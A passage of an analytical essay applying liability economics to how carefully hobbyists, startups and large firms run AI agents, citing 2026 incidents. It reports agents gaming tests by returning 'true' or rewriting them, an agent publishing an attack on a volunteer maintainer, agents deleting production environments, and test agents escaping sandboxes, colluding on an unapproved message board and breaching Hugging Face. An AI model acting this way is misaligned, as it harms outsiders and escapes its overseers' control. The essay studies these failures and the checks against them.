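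Visible panels are evidence that tens of thousands of people are careless, to varying degrees. A panel protected by a long random token is much less risky than one with a one-letter password. SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations it saw to be vulnerable.

The claim about hobbyists also depends on who owned these installations, which the scans mostly can't show. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) looked up the internet connections behind 2,500 addresses and found that commercial hosting and cloud companies supplied 98.6% of them. Only 20 were on the networks of internet service providers and 16 on business-class connections. More than 16 could have belonged to businesses, since a student and a corporate engineer can rent the same kind of server from the same company. CyberDesserts makes this point about the Censys data, which included machines at large hosts such as DigitalOcean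 and Google Cloud. Judging only by the price, the student is probably the more typical customer for a hobby program on a server that costs about $5.

Cruz used Bitsight's records of which organisation owns each internet address to group installations by sector. Technology came first because it includes hosting companies, so a hobbyist's rented server counts as part of the technology industry. Some installations were at addresses belonging to healthcare, finance, government and insurance organisations, which Cruz took as a sign that OpenClaw may already be running inside corporate networks. SecurityScorecard's most affected industries were information services, technology, manufacturing and telecommunications. That ranking is hard to interpret because an address that belongs to a telecommunications company may be a customer's home connection. Neither analysis sorted the owners by size.

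Evidence from inside companies is more useful, because there the scanning company can tell whose machine it is. Bitdefender (2026), whose security software runs on business computers, found employees using single-line commands to install OpenClaw on company machines, with broad access to the terminal and disk, and described hundreds of agents. Balilti (2026), in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, reported that employees were using OpenClaw at 22% of the customers of Token Security, the company that commissioned one of the Alliance's surveys. The figure came from less than a week of analysis, during the first rush of interest in the program.

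Token Security profits from this sort of discovery. One curious employee is also enough to put a company of 20,000 people into the 22%, so the figure is a better measure of how many companies have an enthusiast than of how many tolerate careless agents.

Balilti's hypothetical example shows how a single enthusiast can give an agent access to company data. An employee installs the agent on a personal laptop, controls it through WhatsApp and connects it to the company's Slack workspace, including internal channels, direct messages and files. The employee can then ask for last quarter's revenue from anywhere, and the answer leaves the company through a consumer chat app, with no corporate record. The company may have strict rules for its official agents and answer every survey question about them honestly, but its security team would have no control over this one. Anyone who scanned the laptop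 from outside would think it belonged to a hobbyist.

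## Why small principals might take less care

Surveys and scans haven't settled whether small principals take less care, but there are good reasons to expect that they do. People who can't pay for the harm they cause gain less from preventing it. Setting up controls costs about as much for one agent as for fifty. People without technical staff tend to keep a program's default settings, and few have a compliance officer, auditor or insurer who might ask about those settings. All four reasons also apply to some organisations that aren't small.

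### People who can't pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if that person couldn't pay what a court might order. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

In Shavell's model, a person chooses how much to spend on care, x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less with each extra bit of care. An accident does harm L to other people. The efficient amount of care minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a person who owns only y, which is less than L, can never pay more than y. If they are neutral about risk, they minimise x + p(x)y and so take less care than is efficient. Shavell proved that care rises with assets, and that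 people with few enough assets take no care at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent could do $1 million of harm to other people, and that a $2,000 precaution, such as hiring someone to restrict its access, would cut the chance of that harm from 5% to 1%. The precaution reduces expected harm by $40,000, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But a principal with only $20,000 to lose would spend $2,000 to cut their expected payment from $1,000 to $200, so they skip it. A principal with $1 million to lose saves the full $40,000 and buys it. The break-even point is $50,000, because cutting the chance of losing that much by four percentage points saves $2,000.

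These figures assume strict liability, the rule that whoever causes harm pays for it. Under the other main rule, negligence, people who took proper care owe nothing. Taking the precaution then removes the whole expected payment instead of four-fifths of it, and the dividing line drops to $40,000. Shavell likewise found that a lack of assets reduces care less under negligence than under strict liability.

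| What the principal can lose (invented) | Expected payment without the precaution | With it, strict liability | With it, negligence | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $0 | No |
| $45,000 | $2,250 | $450 | $0 | Only under negligence |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 | Yes |

The same limit affects whether a principal runs the agent at all. With the precaution, the agent costs $12,000 in care and expected harm, so it should be run only if it brings its owner at least that much benefit. The principal with $20,000 skips the precaution and expects to pay only $1,000, so they would run an agent worth $3,000 to them even though it exposes other people to $50,000 of expected harm.

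This result depends on how far the harm an agent could do exceeds its principal's assets, so a lack of money alone isn't enough to produce it. If the agent could do no more than $20,000 of harm, the same principal could pay for all of it. The precaution would then prevent only $800 of expected harm, and skipping it would be sensible rather than reckless. A freelancer with little money and the passwords of thirty shops could cause far more harm than they could pay for. So could some large companies. Shavell's example was an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant, which could cause losses in the billions.

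The model also assumes that victims find the person responsible and win in court. If the principal with $1 million expected victims to find them only one time in 25, the precaution would save them $1,600 on average, so they would skip it too. Anonymity can therefore weaken the motive to take care as much as a lack of money can.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

An anonymous principal was behind one of the best-known OpenClaw incidents. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement to Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, for a task the project had labelled as suitable for newcomers. Willison (2026), writing on 12 February, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crustacean emoji on the account's profile, which pointed to OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal.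 The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the account Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator called the agent a social experiment to find out whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator didn't explain why they left it running for six days after it published the attack.

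This operator took sensible precautions against their own losses. The set-up closely resembles the hobbyist's spare computer with throwaway accounts, but this agent could also publish, and Shambaugh bore the loss. Letting the agent write about a named stranger without approval was reckless, because deleting a blog post doesn't remove the copies or make readers forget it. Using several providers made things worse by removing a check that one of them might have supplied.

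The case fits the theory that people guard against harm to themselves and neglect harm to others. It is much weaker evidence about poverty, because outsiders can't verify the operator's anonymous statement, and it doesn't indicate the operator's income or employer. A well-paid engineer at a large firm could have run the same experiment at home.

Ars Technica, a professional newsroom, also treated Shambaugh carelessly when its article on the affair attributed to him sentences he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to collect quotes, that his site had blocked it, and that the tool had made up plausible ones. Ars Technica then admitted that the quotes were AI fabrications. The comparison is loose because the mistake involved text rather than an agent's permissions, but Ars Technica had editors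 and a reputation to lose, and unlike the operator it could not stay anonymous.

### The cost of setting up controls

Some controls take the same work however many agents they cover. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a company spends $2,000 working out what access an agent needs and building a restricted set-up that it can reuse. With 50 similar agents, that comes to $40 each, while a hobbyist with one agent would pay the whole $2,000.

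If the set-up prevents $400 of expected harm per agent, the company prevents $20,000 of harm and the hobbyist prevents $400. The hobbyist is right not to spend $2,000 on it, even counting harm to everyone else. Fixed costs can therefore explain why small users have fewer controls without showing that they are reckless. The exception is a hobbyist whose one agent has a great deal of reach, because preventing $40,000 of expected harm easily justifies the cost.

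OpenClaw's sandbox is an example of a precaution that takes effort to set up. It confines the agent's tools to a container, from which they can't access most of the computer. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the default method uses Docker, and users must first build an image, the template for the container. Those who installed OpenClaw through the npm package service have to paste in the build commands themselves, and sandboxed runs fail until they do. The sandbox also has no internet connection by default, so the agent can't install extra software inside it until the user changes more settings. An engineer may finish all this in minutes, and a company needs only one employee who can do it, but someone who has never heard of Docker may well give up.

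Small users have the advantage of easily knowing what they are running. Someone with a single agent can probably list everything they connected it to. Many of the enterprises that EMA surveyed had no such list, and a company can't restrict an agent it has lost track of. The effort needed to control each agent may fall as an organisation grows, then rise again once nobody can keep count.

### The settings OpenClaw comes with

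Users who don't want to build a sandbox get the developers' defaults, which in OpenClaw favour convenience. In February 2026, the month of the Matplotlib incident, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) described the sandbox as optional, with tools running directly on the user's machine when it is off. The July edition stated that sandboxing is off by default.

OpenClaw loosened its approval settings in April. Its notes for version 2026.4.2 (OpenClaw, 2026) announced that commands on the host machine would run by default in "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), with full permission and no prompts. By early May, OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* described this as the normal behaviour unless the user tightened the settings, and it still gave the same defaults in late November.

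With these settings, a new installation runs commands on the user's own computer, outside any sandbox, without asking. The developers don't recommend this for everyone, and in July they called full permission "powerful" and advised users to prefer allowlists (lists of commands the agent may run). By default, OpenClaw also blocks a command if it needs a person's approval and can't reach anyone. That rule seldom applies to people who keep the other defaults, because their agents don't ordinarily ask.

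OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) introduced finer controls. Users can set each session (one continuing conversation with the agent) to read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, but only administrators can choose full access. Existing sessions without such a setting kept their old permissions, so someone who installed the program in spring and updated it in August could have gone on as before.

There is little evidence that small users in particular keep default settings. New users of Claude Code mostly left its approval prompts on, but they may have worked for organisations of any size. Tens of thousands of people opened OpenClaw's control panel to the internet, although it is closed by default.

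These two findings are compatible if people change a setting mainly when it gets in their way. An approval prompt interrupts them, and a closed control panel stops them from reaching their assistant by phone. A default that lets the agent do everything bothers nobody until something goes wrong, so loose defaults probably last longer than strict ones.

An employee who installs OpenClaw on a company laptop starts with the same settings as a hobbyist. The premise about defaults therefore applies to anyone who sets up an agent without a security team's help, including many people at large firms. It also can't explain every accident, since Yue lost her emails in February, before the April change.

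### Insurers, auditors and professional bodies

A large company usually has staff whose job is to ask whether a new system is safe, and its insurer may ask too. Hobbyists seldom have either, and Shavell's model explains why they don't buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought full cover against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never otherwise bear.

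For the invented principal with $20,000, the share is 98%. A fair premium for $1 million of cover would be $50,000 without the precaution, which is more than they own, and $10,000 with it. Few people would spend half of what they own to protect strangers from a loss that they could mostly avoid paying for.

Requiring such people to insure their agents would help only if the insurer could tell how careful they were. An insurer that could see a $2,000 precaution would cut the premium by $40,000, giving the owner good reason to take it. Shavell showed that if the insurer couldn't observe care, fully insured people would take none, and would be less careful than uninsured people who risked losing their savings. He thought insurers could check equipment more easily than behaviour. When the policy starts, an insurer could confirm that an agent runs in a sandbox, but it would struggle to learn whether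 the owner still reads the approval requests six months later.

A government could instead let people run high-reach agents only if they had enough assets to pay for the damage. Shavell warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005) that such rules may shut out people with few assets who ought to take part. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who have less but would gladly pay the $100,000. A similar rule for agents would let a careless corporation run them but not a careful freelancer who lacked the assets.

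Some small principals answer to a professional body. *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an *Actuarial Review* article about the Matplotlib case, suggests, with a question mark, that actuaries would quickly identify and discipline anyone who let AI agents write their professional exams. Members of a licensed profession can lose their livelihood regardless of their wealth. A two-person accountancy practice may therefore have every reason to be careful with client records, even if it could never pay for the damage from a leak. The argument that small principals might take less care is much stronger for hobbyists than for small professional firms.

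Employing such people doesn't guarantee care either. Most of the enterprises in EMA's survey didn't apply least privilege, though they were the sort of organisation that has auditors.

### Losses that fall on the user

Shavell's argument is about harm to other people, but careless users often harm themselves. In 2026, a coding agent used by PocketOS, a small company, reportedly deleted the company's production database. Such a loss hurts the company immediately, whether or not anybody sues.

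Self-inflicted losses can restore the motive for care, because they aren't limited to what a court could seize. A founder may have $20,000 in the bank and a business that would have earned $100,000 next year. If the $2,000 precaution cut the chance of destroying that business from 5% to 1%, it would be worth $4,000 to the founder, so it would be worth buying. The risk of losing things with no market price, such as the only copies of a family's photographs, can also motivate care.

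Having a reason to be careful doesn't give someone the skill, though. Lemkin badly wanted to keep his data but didn't know how the database worked. Yue had both the motive and the skill. If the reports about PocketOS are right, its interest in keeping its data wasn't enough to save the data.

Self-interest also gives small users more reason to prevent some harms than others. Losing a database stops the owner's work the same day, whereas a leak leaves the business running and harms the customers whose details are in it. This suggests that small users will take more care over backups than over preventing leaks. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a survey easily could, by asking small firms whether they can restore their data and which records their agents can read.

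### Large firms that act through small ones

A large company can also make itself judgment proof on purpose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposure to substances that cause disease many years later. The huge potential damages give a company a strong incentive to avoid paying, and the long delay gives it many ways to do so. One way is to leave the dangerous work to a separate, smaller firm with few assets to seize. In a book chapter with the same title, they linked changes in liability rules, including those of the early 1970s, to the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. The link suggests deliberate avoidance but doesn't prove it, because new small firms appear for many other reasons.

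In the invented example, a corporation with $1 million to lose buys the precaution. If it hands the agent and its customer records to a contractor with only $20,000 to lose, the contractor skips the precaution. The chance of harm goes back up to 5%, and the corporation no longer expects to pay for it. The small firm would then look reckless in a survey, although a large one set up the arrangement and benefited from it.

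The fit with AI agents is imperfect. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so a company wouldn't have decades to move assets out of reach, though people may not discover a data leak for a long time. The corporation would also keep some of the risk, since its customers would blame it for the leak and might leave. Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay for its subsidiary, which Shavell lists among the remedies because it gives the parent a reason to supervise. Still, companies already let outside suppliers connect agents to their data, as Salesloft's customers did with Drift, and a supplier can have far less money than the companies whose records it holds. This can weaken the supplier's motive to take care, even if the companies don't intend to escape liability.

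### Copying safe settings

Small users don't have to design their own controls. Singapore's IMDA offers free advice on OpenClaw, and OpenClaw includes a "cautious" preset. With this preset, the agent runs commands on its allowlist, asks before running any others, and blocks them if nobody can answer. By November 2026 users could apply it with one command, after stopping the program if it was running.

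This largely answers the argument from poverty. The principal with $20,000 refused the precaution because it cost $2,000 and would have saved them only $800. They would accept it at any price below $800, and somebody with only $5,000 would accept it at any price below $200. If the precaution takes only a few minutes' work, the theory predicts that almost everybody will take it, rich or poor.

Shavell counts care as effort as well as money, however, and a cautious agent still takes effort to run after the first day. It interrupts its owner and may sit idle overnight because nobody answered a prompt. Users also have to know that the preset exists, unless the supplier makes the safe setting the default, as Replit did when it separated its customers' development and live databases. OpenClaw's change in April instead gave every user who never opened the settings an agent that acts without asking.

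## Why well-funded companies might take less care

In Shavell's model, taking care requires money and effort. For a company with competitors, the time it takes also matters, because a rival may release the same feature and win the customer while staff are still checking an agent's work. Even a cautious preset that takes one command to switch on can slow work down afterwards.

Competition may make well-funded companies careless too. Companies that release software faster win customers and investors, so managers set targets for using AI. The agents then produce more than staff can review, and so many teams share responsibility for the output that none has much reason to stop it. If this is right, some of the most careless users of agents are also among the best funded, and their agents can affect many people.

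### What a company gains by skipping review

Suppose people at a software company read every change its coding agents make before it goes live (the numbers are invented). If the company drops this review, it releases features sooner and earns an extra $2.5 million a year. It also takes on an extra 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost it $20 million, an expected loss of $400,000 a year. On average the company gains $2.1 million a year, so anyone who considered only the company's finances would drop the review.

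The company's accounts leave out harm to other people. If the failure would also do $150 million of damage to customers, and the company never compensated them, the customers' expected loss would be $3 million a year, more than the company gains. A hobbyist who stops checking an agent has no comparable gain, because they save a few evenings but don't win any customers.

The company could badly underestimate the risk and still profit from dropping the review, until the extra chance of failure reached 12.5% a year or the failure cost it $125 million.

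Making the company pay for the harm might not be enough either. If customers stood to lose $80 million and courts made the company pay all of it, the expected cost would rise to $2 million a year, still less than the $2.5 million gain. Taking the risk would be acceptable if the gain were new value, such as customers getting a useful feature sooner. But if the company took those sales from a rival, the rival would lose as much as the company gained, and the public would bear the extra risk without any benefit. Shavell's model doesn't include rivals, so it leaves out this reason for taking too little care.

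The table shows the first company's expected yearly gain or loss if two such companies compete and each can gain the $2.5 million only at the other's expense.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | $0 | $2.5 million loss |
| Company drops review | $2.1 million gain | $0.4 million loss |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $2.1 million better off without the review. If both drop it, neither gains any customers, and each takes on a new expected loss of $400,000. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to punish badly controlled AI, but they listed fierce competition among the ways they could be wrong. This example is roughly how competition would prevent that punishment.

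Startups can have an even stronger motive to take less care. Suppose a startup has enough money left for a year and a 50% chance of raising more. If faster releases would lift that chance to 60%, an extra 2% chance of ruin will hardly deter its founders. Its investors can't normally lose more than they put in, however much its customers lose.

This argument depends on review being slow and speed being very valuable, and both vary between markets. A company that sells payroll software on five-year contracts gains little from releasing a feature in March instead of April.

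### Targets for using AI

Managers at some companies have directly pressured staff to use AI. Shopify made effective use of it "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). *If Amazon Ring staff want a promotion* (Lazarus, July 2025) reported that employees of Amazon's smart-home business had to prove they had used AI before they could be promoted. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely (*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, 2026).

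An engineer can meet a target for weekly AI use by asking for one short function and reading every line. Output targets are more dangerous, because a change counts towards the total whether or not anybody has read it properly.

Amazon seems to have reconsidered measuring AI use. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reported in November that the company's guidelines for engineers now emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. That is an improvement, although managers can easily treat speed as one of those results. The same article describes a team that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

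### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. It has several hundred engineers and sets no limit on their spending on AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can check before somebody merges it into the main version.

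The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The researchers' more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that the AI tools themselves increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

The target seems to have affected output less than the tools did. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target, but it rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The announcement did lead many developers to adopt AI, so it probably raised output indirectly.

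Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1 times over early 2025 while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. So roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review.

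Human review slowed the company down, as the competition argument assumes. Among pull requests on which a human reviewer commented, the slowest tenth took at least about 73 hours in 2026 and at least 114 hours at the worst point. The company recovered its speed mainly by sending fewer changes through human review.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Reverts, which undo changes already merged, declined slightly as a share of pull requests. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the researchers also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

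A firm with a generous budget and an output target did end up with less human review, which supports the argument about well-funded companies. But the revert rate held steady, which is evidence against calling this reckless. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, more of those faults would have got through as review declined, and developers would have had to revert more changes.

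But reverts are a poor way to detect rare disasters. A company that took on the invented 2% yearly risk would have a 98% chance of getting through the year without a disaster, in which case its records would look as clean as this one's. Developers also can't revert a fault that nobody has noticed, such as a flaw that lets one customer read another's messages. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

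### Whether skipping review is a company habit

*On Autopilot?* (2026) suggests that competition can't be the whole explanation, since people also skip review when they have no sales target. It looked at open-source projects, where many contributors are volunteers with no investors to please. Among merged pull requests that a person had written with AI, 79% received no review or comment from anyone else. Some of these projects may have had nobody else to ask, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 32% at He and colleagues' company.

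*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller effect across 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests written without AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those written with it. The gap disappeared in results weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people were responsible for it.

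Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from the study's "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. This was the lowest rate of any group. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents of this kind were in use, so some of these people may always have worked with little supervision.

An engineer running dozens of agents can't realistically read everything they produce. The headline of Doerrfeld (2026), *One engineer, 50 agents*, refers to a team at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. If each of 50 agents proposed four changes a day and each change took ten minutes to read (both figures are invented), one day's output would take about 33 hours to review. A hobbyist with one agent working at the same rate could review its output in 40 minutes.

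Many developers sometimes skip checks on AI-written code even though they don't trust it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. It found that 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's record). James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some of his clients complained of "lazy engineering", in which developers under pressure to deliver give the AI too much freedom.

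### StrongDM's unread code

StrongDM, a venture-funded company whose software controls access to other companies' systems, has deliberately abandoned human code review in one team. McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, described the team in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. He and two colleagues started it in July 2025, and its rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code.

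The team needed something to replace the reviewer. It first asked its agents to pass ordinary tests, but they took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true", which passed a narrow test but did nothing useful. An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

The team then wrote "scenarios", which describe how a user would work with the product from start to finish. It often stored them outside the code, where the agents that wrote the software couldn't tailor their work to them. A language model judges each run, and the team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

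Agents built working imitations of six services that StrongDM's software connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive, so that the team could run these scenarios safely. The team can run thousands an hour against the imitations and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services. This is a real check under the definition of reckless delegation, because an agent's mistake during testing damages only a copy.

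The programmer Simon Willison saw the team's work on a visit in October 2025. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) was most impressed by the imitation services and compared the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team. But he wrote that security software was the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

Willison also had doubts about the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text AI providers charge for. He put this at about $20,000 a month per engineer, a hundred times the price of his own $200 subscription. Hobbyists could easily copy the rule against reading code, but few could afford the testing that is supposed to make it safe.

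Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that testing works because the tester makes different mistakes from the author. When AI both writes and judges the code, the AI writer and the AI judge may share blind spots, and more test scenarios won't fully solve that. The paper adds that nobody knows who would be liable if a fault that no human had seen broke a customer's access controls, and that insurers have no category for such software.

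Satisfaction also seems a weak measure of security. A flaw that lets a dismissed employee log back in could leave every ordinary user satisfied, and a scenario would reveal it only if someone had thought to include a dismissed employee. McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores, defect counts or results from outside security testers, so readers can't tell how well the method works.

His account gives little direct support to the competition premise. He says the team began because models had become reliable enough for long coding tasks, and he doesn't mention a rival. Willison was the one who raised competition, noting that competitors might clone a company's newest features with a few hours of agent work. If so, releasing a feature first is worth less than it used to be, which weakens the case for skipping review. But a company that expects to be copied quickly may also feel it has to release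 constantly.

### Amazon's coding agent and a 13-hour interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been involved in an interruption at AWS two months earlier. *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, by Jacobs, summarises the account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes without human intervention. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment for a service that shows customers their spending, and the interruption lasted 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Three employees said that Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI tools, had been involved in an earlier outage.

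Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any tool or manual action could have had the same effect. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reported a slightly different answer from Amazon, that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service.

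The Financial Times relied on anonymous staff, and Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so neither account is neutral. But they agree on the points that matter most here. Amazon said the engineer had more access than expected, and it later added safeguards that included mandatory peer review for production access. Kiro apparently acted with the engineer's permissions and without a second person's approval.

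Amazon's defence therefore doesn't clear it of recklessness. Whether delegation is reckless depends on how much access the agent has and what checks are in place, and Amazon blames the access. A person with that role could have made the same mistake, but they might have hesitated before deleting a live system. A company loses that safeguard when it lets an agent work unattended. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all, and that nobody should have that much access without peer review.

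The outages did little harm, and a senior AWS employee quoted by Jacobs called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Neither Amazon nor the staff Jacobs quotes blame the 80% target for the decision to let Kiro run unattended, so a link between the two is only a guess.

Another dispute followed in March, over Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including six hours in which shoppers couldn't check out. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said that Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction"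 to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon said that only one of these incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the one involving AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules, although The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* had reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's sign-off.

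If Amazon is right about the causes, the March incidents are weak evidence about agents. Treadwell's note is more useful because in it a senior manager acknowledges that AI use had got ahead of the safeguards. He promised "controlled friction", the same kind of delay that the invented company saves $2.5 million by removing.

### Who inside a company bears the loss

Amazon had a strong reason to want its cloud business to be reliable, since AWS accounted for 57% of its operating profit in 2025, according to Sherwood News. But the people who operate a company's systems have their own reasons to be careful or careless.

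Suppose a manager at the invented company earns a $30,000 bonus for meeting an output target and can meet it only by dropping review. If the failure happens (a 2% chance), the manager loses their job, which would cost them $200,000. The manager's expected loss is $4,000, so they gain $26,000 on average by dropping review. They gain the same amount even if the failure would cost the company $200 million. The company's expected loss would then be $4 million a year, well above the $2.5 million it earns by moving faster.

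In a large company, employees do much of the delegating to AI agents, and what they can lose is a bonus or a job. They are judgment proof in Shavell's sense, meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, even when their employer could. Nobody can recover $200 million from a manager. The argument that hobbyists take less care because they have less to lose treats a large company as a single principal with a lot to lose.

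Dividing the work between teams can make companies less careful. One team may build the agent, another may decide which permissions engineers get, and a third may own the system that the agent changes. Each can reasonably assume that somebody else has checked. A hobbyist who set up everything alone can't assume that, though many don't check anyway.

Companies can correct some of this. They can judge managers on incidents as well as output, or make one named person responsible for each agent's access. Amazon says it has examined its failures for more than two decades through a process called Correction of Error. Mandatory peer review means a second person has to agree before anyone changes a live system.

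### Backups, staged releases, security staff and regulators

Large companies can also reasonably reply that review is only one of their protections. They keep backups, release changes to a small group of users first, and employ security staff. In some industries they also answer to regulators. A careless decision by one of their engineers may therefore do less harm than one by a freelancer with no backups.

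The AWS interruption supports this reply. It was temporary and affected one service in one region. The company identified the broad permissions and added safeguards, apparently before the incident became public.

Some of Amazon's agents also have sensible limits. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms on the systems that run Kiro. In one overnight incident, it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer read it and decided what to do. Reading data accounts for 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and Somarouthu says the team can put controls on the rest. This is Amazon's own account, but it shows that teams in the same company can differ in how carefully they delegate.

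In the invented example, if staged releases reduced the cost of a failure from $20 million to $2 million, the expected loss would fall from $400,000 to $40,000. Dropping review would then be even more profitable, and it might also be reasonable, because the remaining checks would be more proportionate to the possible harm.

Staged releases and backups protect much better against crashes than against leaks. If a fault stops customers from paying, a staged release usually reveals it within hours, and a backup restores what an agent has deleted. Neither helps if an agent's change exposes customer records without anyone noticing, so large companies, like small users, may protect themselves better than they protect other people.

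Security staff and regulators partly counter this, though most of the enterprises in EMA's survey didn't apply least privilege. Regulators may also struggle with a company like StrongDM because, as Stanford Law School points out, no auditing method covers software that agents built and tested against imitations.

The reply is weakest for well-funded startups. They face the strongest pressure to grow, can afford to run many agents, and may hold thousands of customers' records before they hire anyone to protect the data. They may also have no regulator and no backup of their live database.

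## How AI developers ran their own agents in 2026

In 2026 several companies that build AI models reported that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. These companies have the money and large security teams that startups and hobbyists lack, and nobody knows more about what their agents can do. If having more resources made users more careful, these companies should run their own agents carefully.

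### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work alone in sandboxes without internet access, apart from a shared internal service for installing software. The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this while looking for answers to the test.

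The evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises their findings, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a message board that OpenAI never approved. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

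According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, obtained passwords and keys for its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the security tests, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had no part in those tests, but it had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions to find this out. The agents also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

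OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws. That failure alone could count as a mistake made despite due care, but OpenAI also had better checks that it didn't use. Its products have several layers of protection, including a system that reviews an agent's actions. It also had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, which covered most of the coding agents used by its own staff but not these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this is the company's own judgement in hindsight and may be optimistic. The cost of setting up controls can excuse a hobbyist with one agent, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI, which had already built them.

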